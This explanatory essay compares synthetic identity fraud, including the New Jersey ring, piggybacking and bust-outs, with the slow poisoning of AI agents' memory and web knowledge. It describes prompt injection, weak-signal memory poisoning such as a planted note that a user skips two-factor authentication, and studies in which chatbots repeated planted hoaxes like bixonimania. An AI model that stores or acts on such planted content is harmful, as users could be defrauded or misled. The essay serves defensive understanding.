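# Fabricated entities and the slow poisoning of AI agents' knowledge: lessons from synthetic identity fraud

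## Synthetic identities, AI agents and the records both depend on

Synthetic identity fraud is the crime of inventing a person, getting lenders to accept that person as real, and borrowing money in the invented name. In February 2019, Corey Cato was renting an apartment in Atlanta under the name "Jason Brown" and had credit cards there in the names of Adam M. Lopez and Carlos Rivera, neither of whom was real. Cato and his partners combined made-up names and birth dates with the Social Security numbers of real people, some of them children, and opened bank and card accounts under the invented identities. In August 2022, a federal judge sentenced him to 94 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California put the banks' losses at about $1.9 million (*Georgia Man Sentenced to Over 7½ Years in Prison*, 2022).

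A lender deciding on a card application usually has little more than records to go on. It asks a credit bureau, a company that keeps a file on each person's applications, accounts and repayments, and judges the applicant by that file. According to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), a bureau opens a new file when an unknown applicant asks for credit, even if the lender says no, and that file is then taken as proof that the applicant exists.

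AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, also act on records of who and what exists. An agent that buys parts for a factory has never visited the supplier and relies on a web page, some reviews and perhaps a note it saved last month. Someone can invent a supplier and plant it in those places, much as Cato's ring planted Lopez and Rivera in the banks' books. A fabricated entity is any invented person, organisation, source, product or condition that a system records as real, and a synthetic identity is the kind that lenders meet.

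### Synthetic and ordinary identity fraud

In ordinary identity theft, the thief poses as a particular living person and spends that person's credit. The victim feels the loss directly, so someone usually notices and reports it fairly soon.

A synthetic identity has no such person behind it. The Federal Reserve describes three ways to make one: fabricate every detail, slightly alter a real person's details, or mix real and false details, most often by attaching an invented name to a real Social Security number. The US government issues these nine-digit numbers, and American lenders use them as a near-universal identifier. If every detail is fabricated, the bank may be the only victim. *Identity Thief sentenced for using a new form of fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, 2017) describes the case of Kelvin Lyles, who built credit histories on false numbers. Investigators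 found details of more than 300 identities in his home.

When the Social Security number is real, it usually belongs to someone who does not check credit reports, such as a child, an elderly or homeless person, or a recent immigrant. Newsday reported that one case on Long Island began when a bank employee called the police about a borrower who owed some $20,000. The borrower was 54, and his Social Security number belonged to a teenager in Ohio. The unpaid debt led to the discovery, but by then the money was gone. Such schemes can run for years. In August 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of New York, announced in *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Pittsford Father and Son on Multiple Fraud* (2026) charges against two men over roughly 1,072 card applications in synthetic names between 2012 and 2024, with losses of about $2.26 million. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

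Synthetic identity fraud is not always easy to separate from identity theft. In 2019 the Federal Reserve remarked that experts offered almost as many definitions of it as there were experts. In 2021 it announced a broad definition, recommended by industry specialists, that covers using a combination of personal details "to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. In a teaching example from *Payment Default Scheme*, part of the Federal Reserve's toolkit for lenders, a man buys three Social Security numbers, keeps the owners' true names and birth dates, and adds only new email addresses, post office boxes and phone accounts. The toolkit counts the results as synthetic identities, though many people would call this plain identity theft. Loss estimates therefore depend a good deal on which definition is used. For the comparison with AI agents, the label matters less than whether anyone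 exists who will see the false record and has reason to object to it. An invented supplier has no true owner to complain that somebody is using its name.

### What an AI agent relies on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its surroundings (for instance by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, defines it more loosely as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools as needed. Under either definition, an agent can act on a false belief, for instance by sending a payment, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

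Most current agents run on a large language model, which on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. The model works on whatever text the surrounding software gives it, and that text disappears when the session ends, so any continuity has to come from outside the model.

Part of an agent's knowledge comes from its memory, the information it saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes factual memory (explicit facts, the user's preferences, the state of the environment), experiential memory (lessons from past successes and failures) and working memory, which serves a single task. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, add procedural memory, stored sets of steps that an agent loads and follows when it meets a matching task. An agent can also search documents on the open web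 or in a mailbox while it works, and it may have a knowledge base that an organisation keeps for it to consult. Other sources are reputation scores, such as seller ratings, review averages and download counts, and whatever the model absorbed in training, which is stored in its numerical weights and changes only when a developer trains it again.

These sources differ in how easily a stranger can write to them. Anyone can put up a web page. Ratings take some effort to fake, and a well-kept knowledge base may be closed to outsiders. Agent memory is different because the agent writes it, using material that other people supplied. Dash and colleagues point out that saved content from web pages, emails and tool outputs later returns as part of the agent's own context, and the agent treats it as trusted knowledge. They found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry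 came from.

Here, "world model" means the stored and retrieved information from which an agent judges what exists and whom to trust. In machine learning, the phrase usually means a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, but the sense used here is closer to a bank's customer records. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a study of agent security, expresses a similar idea when it calls memory systems the foundation of an agent's "worldview".

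### Four stages, each of them ordinary

The fraudster's method has four stages: first record, ageing, corroboration and exploitation. They can overlap, and some schemes skip one.

The first record is the earliest entry, in any system, that lists the invented person or company as real. In credit, this is the new file at the credit bureau. For an agent, it might be a saved note that a certain valve maker exists and ships within a week.

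Ageing gives the entity a normal-looking history over months or years. An invented borrower takes small loans and repays them. An invented valve maker might acquire a product catalogue, a few press notices and some ordinary customer questions, with dates spread over a couple of years.

A second source corroborates a record only if it is independent of the first. *Investigators Bust Nationwide Synthetic ID Fraud Operation Involving Several CUs* (CU Times, 2020) described a ring that allegedly signed its invented people up for phone accounts, rewards cards and library cards, and inserted them into public databases that financial institutions use to verify identity. A bank that checked one of these people against such a database would have found a match, but the match would have been worthless because the same people had written both entries. It can be hard to tell from a lookup alone whether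 two sources are independent.

Exploitation is when the fraudster collects. In credit, the classic form is the bust-out, in which the fraudster takes a few days or weeks to use up all the credit the identity has earned, then disappears. The equivalent for an AI agent would be placing an order with the valve maker or passing a recommendation to its user.

The method works because each step, looked at alone, is something honest people do all the time. The Federal Reserve's toolkit illustrates this with an imaginary fraudster who creates "Shanna Roberts" around a child's Social Security number. Shanna opens seven card accounts in a year, most with limits of about $5,000. She pays on time for four years, and most of the limits rise to around $35,000. A bank employee reviewing any one of those payments would see a good customer. The proof that something is wrong is that the Social Security number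 belongs to a child, which the payments don't show. The child finds out 13 years later and spends three more years clearing his record.

Dash and colleagues use a related term, "weak-signal", for attacks on agents that read like legitimate content. A "strong-signal" attack, by contrast, contains wording that a detector can pick out of the raw text, such as an order to remember something. Their example of a weak-signal attack is a network administration document that mentions, as standard procedure, that users re-enter their credentials at a particular web address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent could save that in a single step, so a low-signal attack need not be slow. In consumer credit the two tend to go together because lenders reward a long history with higher limits.

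### False facts and hidden instructions

Most public discussion of attacks on AI agents concerns prompt injection, in which attackers try to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to transfer money that is invisible to human visitors, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows it.

A false fact can mislead an agent that believes it, even if the agent is never given a malicious command. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates this with an agent shopping for airline tickets. One seller's page offers tickets for £100 and tells the reader to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. Another seller's page offers the same price and contains no command, only a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. If that promise is false, an agent looking for the best deal will still pick the second seller,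 for what seem to be excellent reasons, without having been hijacked.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives an even more mundane example. A user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the attacker gets a snippet of ordinary conversation into the agent's memory that gives the number as 15. The snippet contains no odd wording, no code and no text addressed to the model. Its only defect is that it is false, and Karunanidhi argues that a filter would already need the right answer to detect this.

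That is why the defences differ. A filter against hidden instructions looks for a particular form of text, typically a command addressed to the model. Other defences restrict what untrusted text can cause the agent to do, without trying to detect attacks. A false statement has no distinctive form, and it can mislead an agent without taking control of the program. Karunanidhi tested a memory system that he develops. Its screening pipeline caught about 83% of indirect prompt injections in one test and rejected none of 360 false memories in another. Developers rarely publicise such a poor result for their own product, which is some reason to take the figure seriously, though it covers only one system and one kind of falsehood. Dash and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction. The best of four injection defences they tried, used as supplied, detected 84% of strong-signal attacks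 and 43% of weak-signal ones.

Checking whether a statement is false requires looking outside it. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents, like human fact-checkers, look for other evidence and ask how reliable the source is. This takes time and money, so an agent cannot do it for every sentence it reads. A fraudster can also prepare for this check in the corroboration stage by planting a second source.

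Some attacks use a command to plant a false fact. Dash and colleagues describe a web page containing a command to remember, for future sessions, that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication (the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone). *MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, allows for such attacks by sorting its targets into facts, preferences, instructions and states. A filter might catch the command before the entry is stored. After that, the command may be gone, leaving only a false preference that reads as a fact about the user.

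An invented entity is harder to detect than some other false facts because it doesn't conflict with anything the agent has stored. The wrong playlist count, by contrast, conflicts with a true count that the agent may also have stored. Once the agent accepts that a nonexistent valve maker is real, it can also accept claims about the company's prices, bank details and opinion of competitors. Credit files work this way too, since every later account depends on the first entry.

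### How far the comparison might go

Synthetic identity fraud relies almost entirely on false facts. The lender follows its own rules but reaches the wrong result because the facts are false, not because someone has secretly instructed its computer to approve the loan. The fraud case should therefore be more useful for understanding agents that accept false information than agents that follow planted instructions.

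Even there the fit is uncertain. A longer credit history helps a synthetic identity get credit, but it is not obvious that an agent gives a two-year-old record any more weight than one from this morning. Lenders can, at least in principle, ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, number and birth date belong together, while no comparable office keeps a list of real products or medical conditions. A bust-out also leaves an unpaid bill, which is how banks learn that the borrower doesn't exist. If an agent recommends an imaginary supplier's report attacking its competitors, it may leave no trace that anyone would think to follow up. How much of the fraudster's method and of lenders' knowledge about stopping it carries over to agents depends on how records are created in each setting and what happens to them afterward.

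## How a synthetic identity is created, aged and cashed out

The Federal Reserve's July 2019 paper divides synthetic identity fraud into five steps. The fraudster makes up an identity, applies for credit in its name, keeps applying until a lender approves, builds a good credit history as fast as possible, and finally borrows the maximum and disappears. These steps don't take much technical skill. They work because of how American lenders and credit bureaus share information, and fraudsters exploit some arrangements that exist to help honest borrowers.

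### Making up a person

A Social Security number cost about $1 on the dark web (a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach), according to a price list from the credit bureau Experian that the Federal Reserve reprinted. A bundle with one person's name, number and account details cost $30. The Federal Reserve's example of a finished synthetic identity is "Sam", a married 30-year-old copywriter with two children. Sam's Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old and came from a data breach. His name and birth date are fictitious, his address is a post office box, and the photos on his social media accounts show other people.

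The Federal Reserve calls it identity compilation when a fraudster mixes real and false details, as in Sam's case. Slightly altering real details is identity manipulation, and inventing them all is identity fabrication. A fabricated identity still needs a nine-digit number, but the fraudster can pick one that the Social Security Administration has never issued, which belongs to nobody until the agency assigns it.

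Such numbers used to be easier to spot. The first three digits showed which part of the country a number came from, and the rest followed a predictable order, so a bank could notice when an applicant's number didn't match his background. On June 25, 2011, the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random to protect their integrity and extend the supply. Banks could no longer check where a new number came from, and they found it harder to tell a recently issued number from one that had never been issued. ID Analytics, a company that sells fraud detection, estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a randomised number. Some of those numbers may belong to children born since the change.

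Some people use a false number because they have damaged credit and want a fresh start, not because they are planning a bust-out. Some disreputable credit repair firms sell them nine-digit "credit privacy numbers", which may be unissued Social Security numbers. Law enforcement officials consider it illegal to apply for credit with one, whatever the buyer intends.

### How a rejection creates a file

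When Sam applies for his first card, the lender asks one or more credit bureaus about him, learns that he has no history, and usually turns him down. The inquiry alone opens a file, so the next lender will find him on record.

Nobody has vouched for Sam. The fraudster filled in a form, the lender forwarded the details, and the bureau stored them. When another lender looks Sam up, the fraudster's claims come back as information from a credit bureau. This is a form of laundering, which here means passing untrusted content through a second source so that its origin is no longer visible. The lender that forwarded the details was not careless, since it turned down an applicant it knew nothing about.

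The bureaus probably could not stop opening such files, because everyone with a credit history once had none. An 18-year-old or a recent immigrant applying for a first card looks a lot like Sam.

The bureaus also presume that the first person to use a Social Security number for credit is its rightful owner. Anyone who later uses the same number, including the real owner, has to prove who they are. The presumption is probably right most of the time, but a fraudster who takes a five-year-old's number gets a 13-year head start. Besides a ruined credit file, the owner may eventually face rejected tax returns, denied disability benefits or errors in health records.

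Some data suggest that fraudsters made more use of this opening after 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) says that synthetic identities tend to appear first in a credit bureau's records, with no earlier record such as a birth or a driver's licence. The data company LexisNexis found that the number of new identities first reported by a credit bureau rose by 800% in 2015, while the total number of new identities, allowing for births and immigration, stayed fairly level. LexisNexis sells identity checks, and many of the identities first reported by a credit bureau may have been real, but births and immigration cannot account for a jump of that size.

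Once the file exists, the fraudster keeps applying until a lender agrees. Sometimes this is a high-risk lender, which accepts customers that others refuse. ID Analytics estimated that only a little over half of these applications arrive online. Some fraudsters apply in person at a branch, presumably because bank staff are less likely to suspect that a customer they have met is using an invented identity. Lenders could check a Social Security number with the Social Security Administration, but in 2019 they needed the holder's written consent and usually had to wait several days.

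### Ageing an account, or renting an old one

The slow way to build a synthetic identity's credit history is to use credit responsibly, as the imaginary Shanna Roberts did for four years. A bank's marketing may speed up the process, since a synthetic identity with a high credit score can receive a pre-approved offer for another account.

At any given time most of these accounts look healthy. TransUnion, another credit bureau, found that lenders had written off fewer than 30% of the likely synthetic accounts in a typical portfolio. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest were behaving like ordinary customers for the time being, which helps explain why fraud models designed for ordinary identity theft miss most of them. The entries these accounts add to the file are also accurate except for the person's identity. For example, someone did buy $40 of groceries and pay the bill.

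The fast way to age a synthetic identity is piggybacking. A cardholder can add someone else to an account as an "authorised user", who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account then appears in the authorised user's credit file with its whole history, including the years before that person joined.

This generous treatment began as a remedy for discrimination. In the 1970s, women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts under their husbands' names alone. In response, a Federal Reserve rule in force since 1975 requires lenders to report accounts for spouses who are authorised users, and to consider that history. Lenders generally report all authorised users without indicating which ones are spouses, so scoring models cannot distinguish spouses from other authorised users. In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' accounts.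 The customer pays a fee, part of which goes to the cardholder, and never receives a card or the account number.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much a rented history could raise a credit score. They took 232,467 real credit records from June 2003 and simulated adding an authorised-user account to each one. The account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on rank, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

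The average score rose by 6.9 points. Among people whose oldest account was less than two years old, it rose by 22.4 points from a starting average of 37.9. Among people with "thin" files, meaning no more than two accounts of their own, it rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Of the thin-file borrowers in subprime, the riskiest band lenders use, 46.8% moved up to near-prime and another 3.6% reached prime. By contrast, only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments moved up to near-prime. The trick therefore helps most when a credit record is short and clean, as a new synthetic identity's is.

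These figures are close to a best case. The added account was in about the top 10% for both age and credit limit, and everyone in the sample already had at least one account of their own, unlike a new synthetic identity. Among actual authorised users, those accounts added only about half a point on average, and about five points for thin files. Since 2003, Fair Isaac has also reduced the weight of authorised-user accounts in its widely used FICO score, and the rival VantageScore ignores them. Even so, the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper cites an estimate by ID Analytics that nearly half of synthetic identities use piggybacking.

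Avery and colleagues also tested what lenders would lose by ignoring these accounts. When they rebuilt the model without them, a standard measure of its accuracy fell from 57.1 to 57.0. Families often share finances and habits, so the accounts have some predictive value, but not much.

Piggybacking can make ageing quick. In the simulation, a person gained a 16-year record of good conduct as soon as the account appeared on their file. Fraudsters can also supply the history themselves. The Federal Reserve describes "sleeper" accounts, which belong to established synthetic identities and lend credibility to newer ones. A single card may have dozens of authorised users who are all synthetic identities.

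### Collecting the money

A bust-out can pay more than the credit limit. In the Federal Reserve's example, a fraudster owes $20,000 on a card and pays it off from a fake bank account. The payment appears on the card account before it has cleared, which frees up the credit line, and the fraudster spends another $20,000. By the time the payment bounces, the fraudster has disappeared with $40,000 in cash or goods. Some fraudsters also report the charges as identity theft to have them reversed.

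The bank's collections team now looks for Sam. If it finds nobody, it may conclude that he was never real, or it may decide that searching further would cost more than it could recover. Sam resembles a customer who fell on hard times, so banks often record the debt as a credit loss, meaning an ordinary unpaid loan. A bank that recognises the fraud can look for other accounts with the same number or address. If it records a credit loss instead, nobody looks for them, and after seven years the bureaus delete the missed payments from Sam's file. The fraudster can then try to use him again.

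### The New Jersey ring

The largest well-documented case combined all of these methods and added one more. In February 2013, prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people, 13 of whom federal agents arrested in four states. The Justice Department's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* described a ring that had invented more than 7,000 people and obtained over 25,000 credit cards in their names. Tahir Lodhi later admitted to leading it, according to the department's *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Pleads Guilty*.

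Prosecutors summed up the method as "make up", "pump up" and "run up". The ring invented people by combining unissued Social Security numbers with false personal details, and received their mail at more than 1,800 houses, apartments and post office boxes. Many of the cards started with low limits. Members made small purchases and regular payments to raise them, according to a 2019 Federal Reserve paper. Members also placed classified ads offering to pay cardholders who would add a name to their accounts. The people who answered didn't know the names were fake. The scheme ran for about ten years and reached 28 states and eight countries.

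The ring stood out for its sham companies, which did little or no real business. The Federal Reserve counts 80 of them, while the Justice Department says "dozens". One use for them was to turn credit into cash. A company got a card terminal from a merchant processor, a firm that handles card payments for shops. Members of the ring charged the fraudulent cards on the terminal without selling anything, and the processor paid the money into the company's bank account. When a processor grew suspicious and closed an account, the ring set up another company and applied for another terminal. Several real jewellery stores around Jersey City also ran the cards for a share of the proceeds.

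The sham companies were also "furnishers", the industry term for businesses that send credit bureaus data about people's accounts. They reported that invented people, supposedly their employees or owners, had paid off debts. They also backdated the opening of accounts so that newly invented people looked like longstanding customers. The bureaus accepted the data as accurate and added it to their files. Some members of the scheme made a business of creating false lines of credit and selling them to other members.

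The ring had in effect become one of the sources that the bureaus trusted. Normally, a fraudster ages an identity by making payments to real lenders and waiting for the history they report to build up. A ring that acts as a furnisher can invent that history, with whatever dates it likes. If it runs several furnishers, they can also appear to corroborate each other.

Somebody needed to check whether the companies reporting to the credit bureaus were real. Reading the borrower's file more carefully would not have helped, because the ring had forged it. An AI agent has a similar problem if it looks up a supplier in a trade directory controlled by whoever invented the supplier.

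The ring spent millions of dollars on addresses and on credit reports, which it apparently used to monitor its fake identities. The Justice Department traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts, and members wired money to Pakistan, India, Romania and elsewhere. Investigators found about $70,000 in one defendant's oven. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, or roughly $29,000 per fake identity, and the Federal Reserve notes speculation by industry experts that the true figure was close to $1 billion.

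The Justice Department's *Ten indicted in $200 million international credit card fraud conspiracy* listed three defendants as still at large in September 2013. Most of those charged eventually pleaded guilty, though prosecutors dropped a few of the cases. The department's *Middlesex County, New Jersey, Man Gets Over Three Years In Jail* reports that Babar Qureshi was sentenced to 46 months. He charged large sums to the cards at complicit merchants, who passed part of the money back to him, and he spent some of it on his mortgage.

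### What the fraud costs

Published estimates of the total damage vary widely. The consultancy Auriemma Group calculated that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, with an average write-off of more than $15,000 per case. *A victimless crime?* (2022), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, put losses at $20 billion for 2020. The same bank's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) put them at more than $35 billion for 2023. It took that figure from FiVerity, a company that sells fraud prevention, and doesn't explain how FiVerity arrived at it.

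The amount that financial institutions report to the government is at the other extreme. They must notify the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, of activity that looks criminal. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that they filed about 3,000 reports on synthetic identities in 2021, covering $182 million.

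GAO thinks the total is probably too low because the reports leave out every synthetic identity that a bank mistook for a customer who couldn't pay. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* explains that the amounts in such reports may include attempted transactions, duplicates and typing errors, so the $182 million isn't really a measure of losses either. Auriemma tried to estimate what lenders actually lost, whether or not they had recognised the fraud, but its figure also omits some losses, including those on store cards.

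TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) measures exposure, which it defines as the amount of credit available to synthetic identities at the end of each year. Total exposure across US car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans rose from $2.0 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2024, then fell to $2.6 billion in 2025. TransUnion sells fraud detection, and it can count only the identities it has classified as synthetic. It also seems to revise its numbers, since the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* quoted a TransUnion figure of $3.3 billion for 2024. The same article gave industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion in annual losses.

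Those industry estimates are hard to reconcile with TransUnion's data. At the end of 2023, the year for which FiVerity claimed losses of more than $35 billion, synthetic identities had access to $3.0 billion in the four kinds of credit that TransUnion tracks. A year-end snapshot misses identities that busted out earlier in the year, and FiVerity may have counted other kinds of fraud, such as theft of government benefits, but those differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* describes a newer vendor estimate that is much closer to TransUnion's figure. In that research, Mitek Systems and Datos Insights put US losses on unsecured credit at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020. A few billion dollars a year is the easiest figure to defend for cards and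 personal loans, but nobody seems to have a reliable count for everything else.

### What generative AI has changed

Generative AI tools, many of them free or cheap, can now do much of the work that used to require a forger or an accomplice. According to the Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?*, they can produce identity documents and utility bills, fill in applications, pass the facial checks that banks use for remote customers, and carry out the everyday transactions that age an account. If certain purchases set off fraud alerts, the software can change their timing or size. The Boston Fed adds that AI can give an invented person a family background by creating records of synthetic parents.

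Evidence of how this affects a fraudster's costs is mostly anecdotal. Fadilpašić's *Web fraud enters a new age* (2026) reported that complete synthetic identities were selling on dark web markets for as little as $200. TransUnion claims that one person with AI-generated identities and a form-filling agent can now do what once took a ring of ten, but offers no supporting data. PYMNTS's *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (2026) argues that because lenders' fraud models look for anomalies, a fraudster can use AI to design a borrower who is statistically unremarkable. That is plausible, though the ring in New Jersey produced thousands of convincing borrowers without AI.

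US application data so far shows no surge in synthetic applicants caused by cheap AI. SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026), which covers account applications from the first half of the year, found that the synthetic fraud rate had fallen slightly from a year earlier. It remained between 0.5% and 0.9% of applications, as in all of the company's previous reports. SentiLink sells fraud detection, so it has little reason to play down the threat. On 170 million applications, even the lower rate would mean 850,000 attempts in six months.

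LexisNexis, by contrast, reported an eightfold rise in synthetic identity fraud worldwide in 2025. According to Biometric Update, nearly half of the cases were in Latin America, where the growth of regulated gambling had created a new target. Both companies could be right, since LexisNexis measured fraud worldwide and SentiLink measured it in American account openings. SentiLink's rate may also have fallen because the fakes have improved and more of them now pass as real. TransUnion suggests that fraudsters may be moving from lenders to less prepared targets such as colleges and hospitals. The available figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

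AI does less to shorten the wait. A program can tend a thousand accounts at once, which makes waiting much less work, but a two-year record of monthly repayments still takes two years to build. To get an older history sooner, a fraudster has to rent one from a stranger or, like Lodhi's ring, control a company that reports to the bureaus.

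## How invented facts and people gain trust on the public web

A credit bureau opens a file only after a lender sends an inquiry, but anyone can publish a web page about a disease or company that doesn't exist. Once a search engine indexes the page, it can appear alongside genuine ones.

Web pages reach a language model through live search or through training. In live search, the software around the model queries a search engine when a user asks a question, then gives the model text from some of the results. A new page can affect answers within days this way, and it usually stops affecting them once it drops out of the index. Training is slower. Developers gather enormous amounts of web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007, and adjust the model's weights until it predicts the text well. Whatever the model learns about an invented disease stays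 in the weights even if the author deletes the page. Readers often can't tell whether the information in an answer came from live search or training.

### A disease that nobody had

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. Its symptoms are sore eyes and pink eyelids, and its supposed cause is blue light from screens. Nature published a full account of the experiment on April 7, 2026.

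In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she created a fake university and a fake researcher because she expected both to count as credible sources. She also spread the word "bixonimania" around the web, starting with posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. Two papers followed on April 26 and May 6 on Preprints.org, where researchers share work before other scientists have reviewed it.

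She made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly translates as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), has a title ending in "an RCT with an r-BS design", and its methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The authors thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for "its work in advanced trickery". They give the wavelengths of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. They also report stronger effects in people with skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

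The abstract is more convincing. Apart from the wavelengths and skin types, it reads like a summary of an ordinary clinical trial, with a control group and statistically significant results. A person or a program that read only the abstract could easily miss that the paper is a joke. The paper also makes bixonimania look older than it is. Its reference list includes two papers with "bixonimania" in their titles that are dated 2023, before Osmanovic Thunström had invented the word. The New Jersey fraud ring similarly backdated accounts for its invented borrowers.

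Chatbots soon began describing the invented condition as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Nature's account, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions put to the chatbots named the condition, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

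Those dates suggest that the information came from live search, because developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a released model. The first paper appeared only in the last week of April, and the second came later, so some answers may have relied on little more than blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment as a lesson about training data, but these early answers probably had little to do with training.

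Getting a chatbot to suggest bixonimania from symptoms alone took some persistence. When Osmanovic Thunström described red or pink eyelids, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

### How a citation became corroboration

In November 2024, three dermatologists at a medical institute in India published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. They studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and found that those with more severe darkening spent more time at screens, averaging 6.6 hours a day in the severe group and 3.1 in the mild group. When discussing that result, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the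 condition and cited the second fake paper.

Anyone who looked up bixonimania after that could find a peer-reviewed article by doctors who had nothing to do with the hoax. But the doctors did not report diagnosing any patients with the condition, and the only source they cited for it was Osmanovic Thunström's paper. Their article added another source but no new evidence. The citation lent the hoax credibility, much as a credit bureau lends credibility to the details in a fraudster's application.

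Osmanovic Thunström believes that a citation in a peer-reviewed journal article made language models treat bixonimania as more real. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the article appeared.

It isn't clear how the reference got into the article. Invented references have become common in medical papers, partly because language models produce them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an earlier audit in which the same researchers flagged thousands of suspected fakes in a large open archive, including 18 of the 30 references in one surgery paper. Those fakes typically combine a plausible title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, so an editor can catch them by following the link. The bixonimania link, however, led to a paper with the right title. To catch the problem,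 an editor would have had to read the title carefully or read the paper itself.

Cureus retracted the article on March 30, 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references in the article, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. That month, chatbots were still giving inconsistent answers about whether bixonimania existed. On April 10, three days after Nature's article, Preprints.org withdrew the second fake paper, which had been online for almost two years. The paper is now headed *Withdrawn* but still carries the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024).

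Several chatbots corrected themselves after the Nature article. By then a search for bixonimania returned news stories about a hoax, so the corrections don't necessarily mean that the chatbots had become better at judging sources.

The experiment also had no control group. Nobody asked the same chatbots about a second invented disease that had no web pages, and language models sometimes treat invented things as real. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models the names of 200 made-up microbes and asked how much was known about each one. Although the models could answer "NA" for an unknown species, about a third of the answers assigned the microbe to a category of known species. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. A chatbot in 2024 might therefore have called bixonimania rare and intriguing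 without drawing on any planted page. Unless the user had brought up blue light first, a chatbot's mention of it is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the name suggests it.

### What a single page can do

A larger and better-controlled test came in October 2026. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied data voids, which are topics on which a search finds little or nothing reliable. They invented 56 false claims and published one web page about each. Before publishing, they asked ChatGPT about each claim and kept only topics on which it found little or no information. If the topic was a familiar concept reworded, they also kept it when ChatGPT found information only about the original concept. This gave them a baseline for ChatGPT, one of the three chatbots they tested.

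One page said that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are painted red because the colour stands out best in humid haze, and credited the finding to a study by an invented Professor Benji Nato. Other pages described invented companies or gave familiar ideas unfamiliar names, such as "dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim, using neutral, excited and sceptical versions of the question.

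The planted page showed up in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. An invented startup called MoneyLedger, said to track how efficiently Singapore spends public money, appeared in eight of its nine answers. The study cost $1,080.

Results depended heavily on where the page was, as these shares of answers show:

| Location of the planted page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
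| Established site, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

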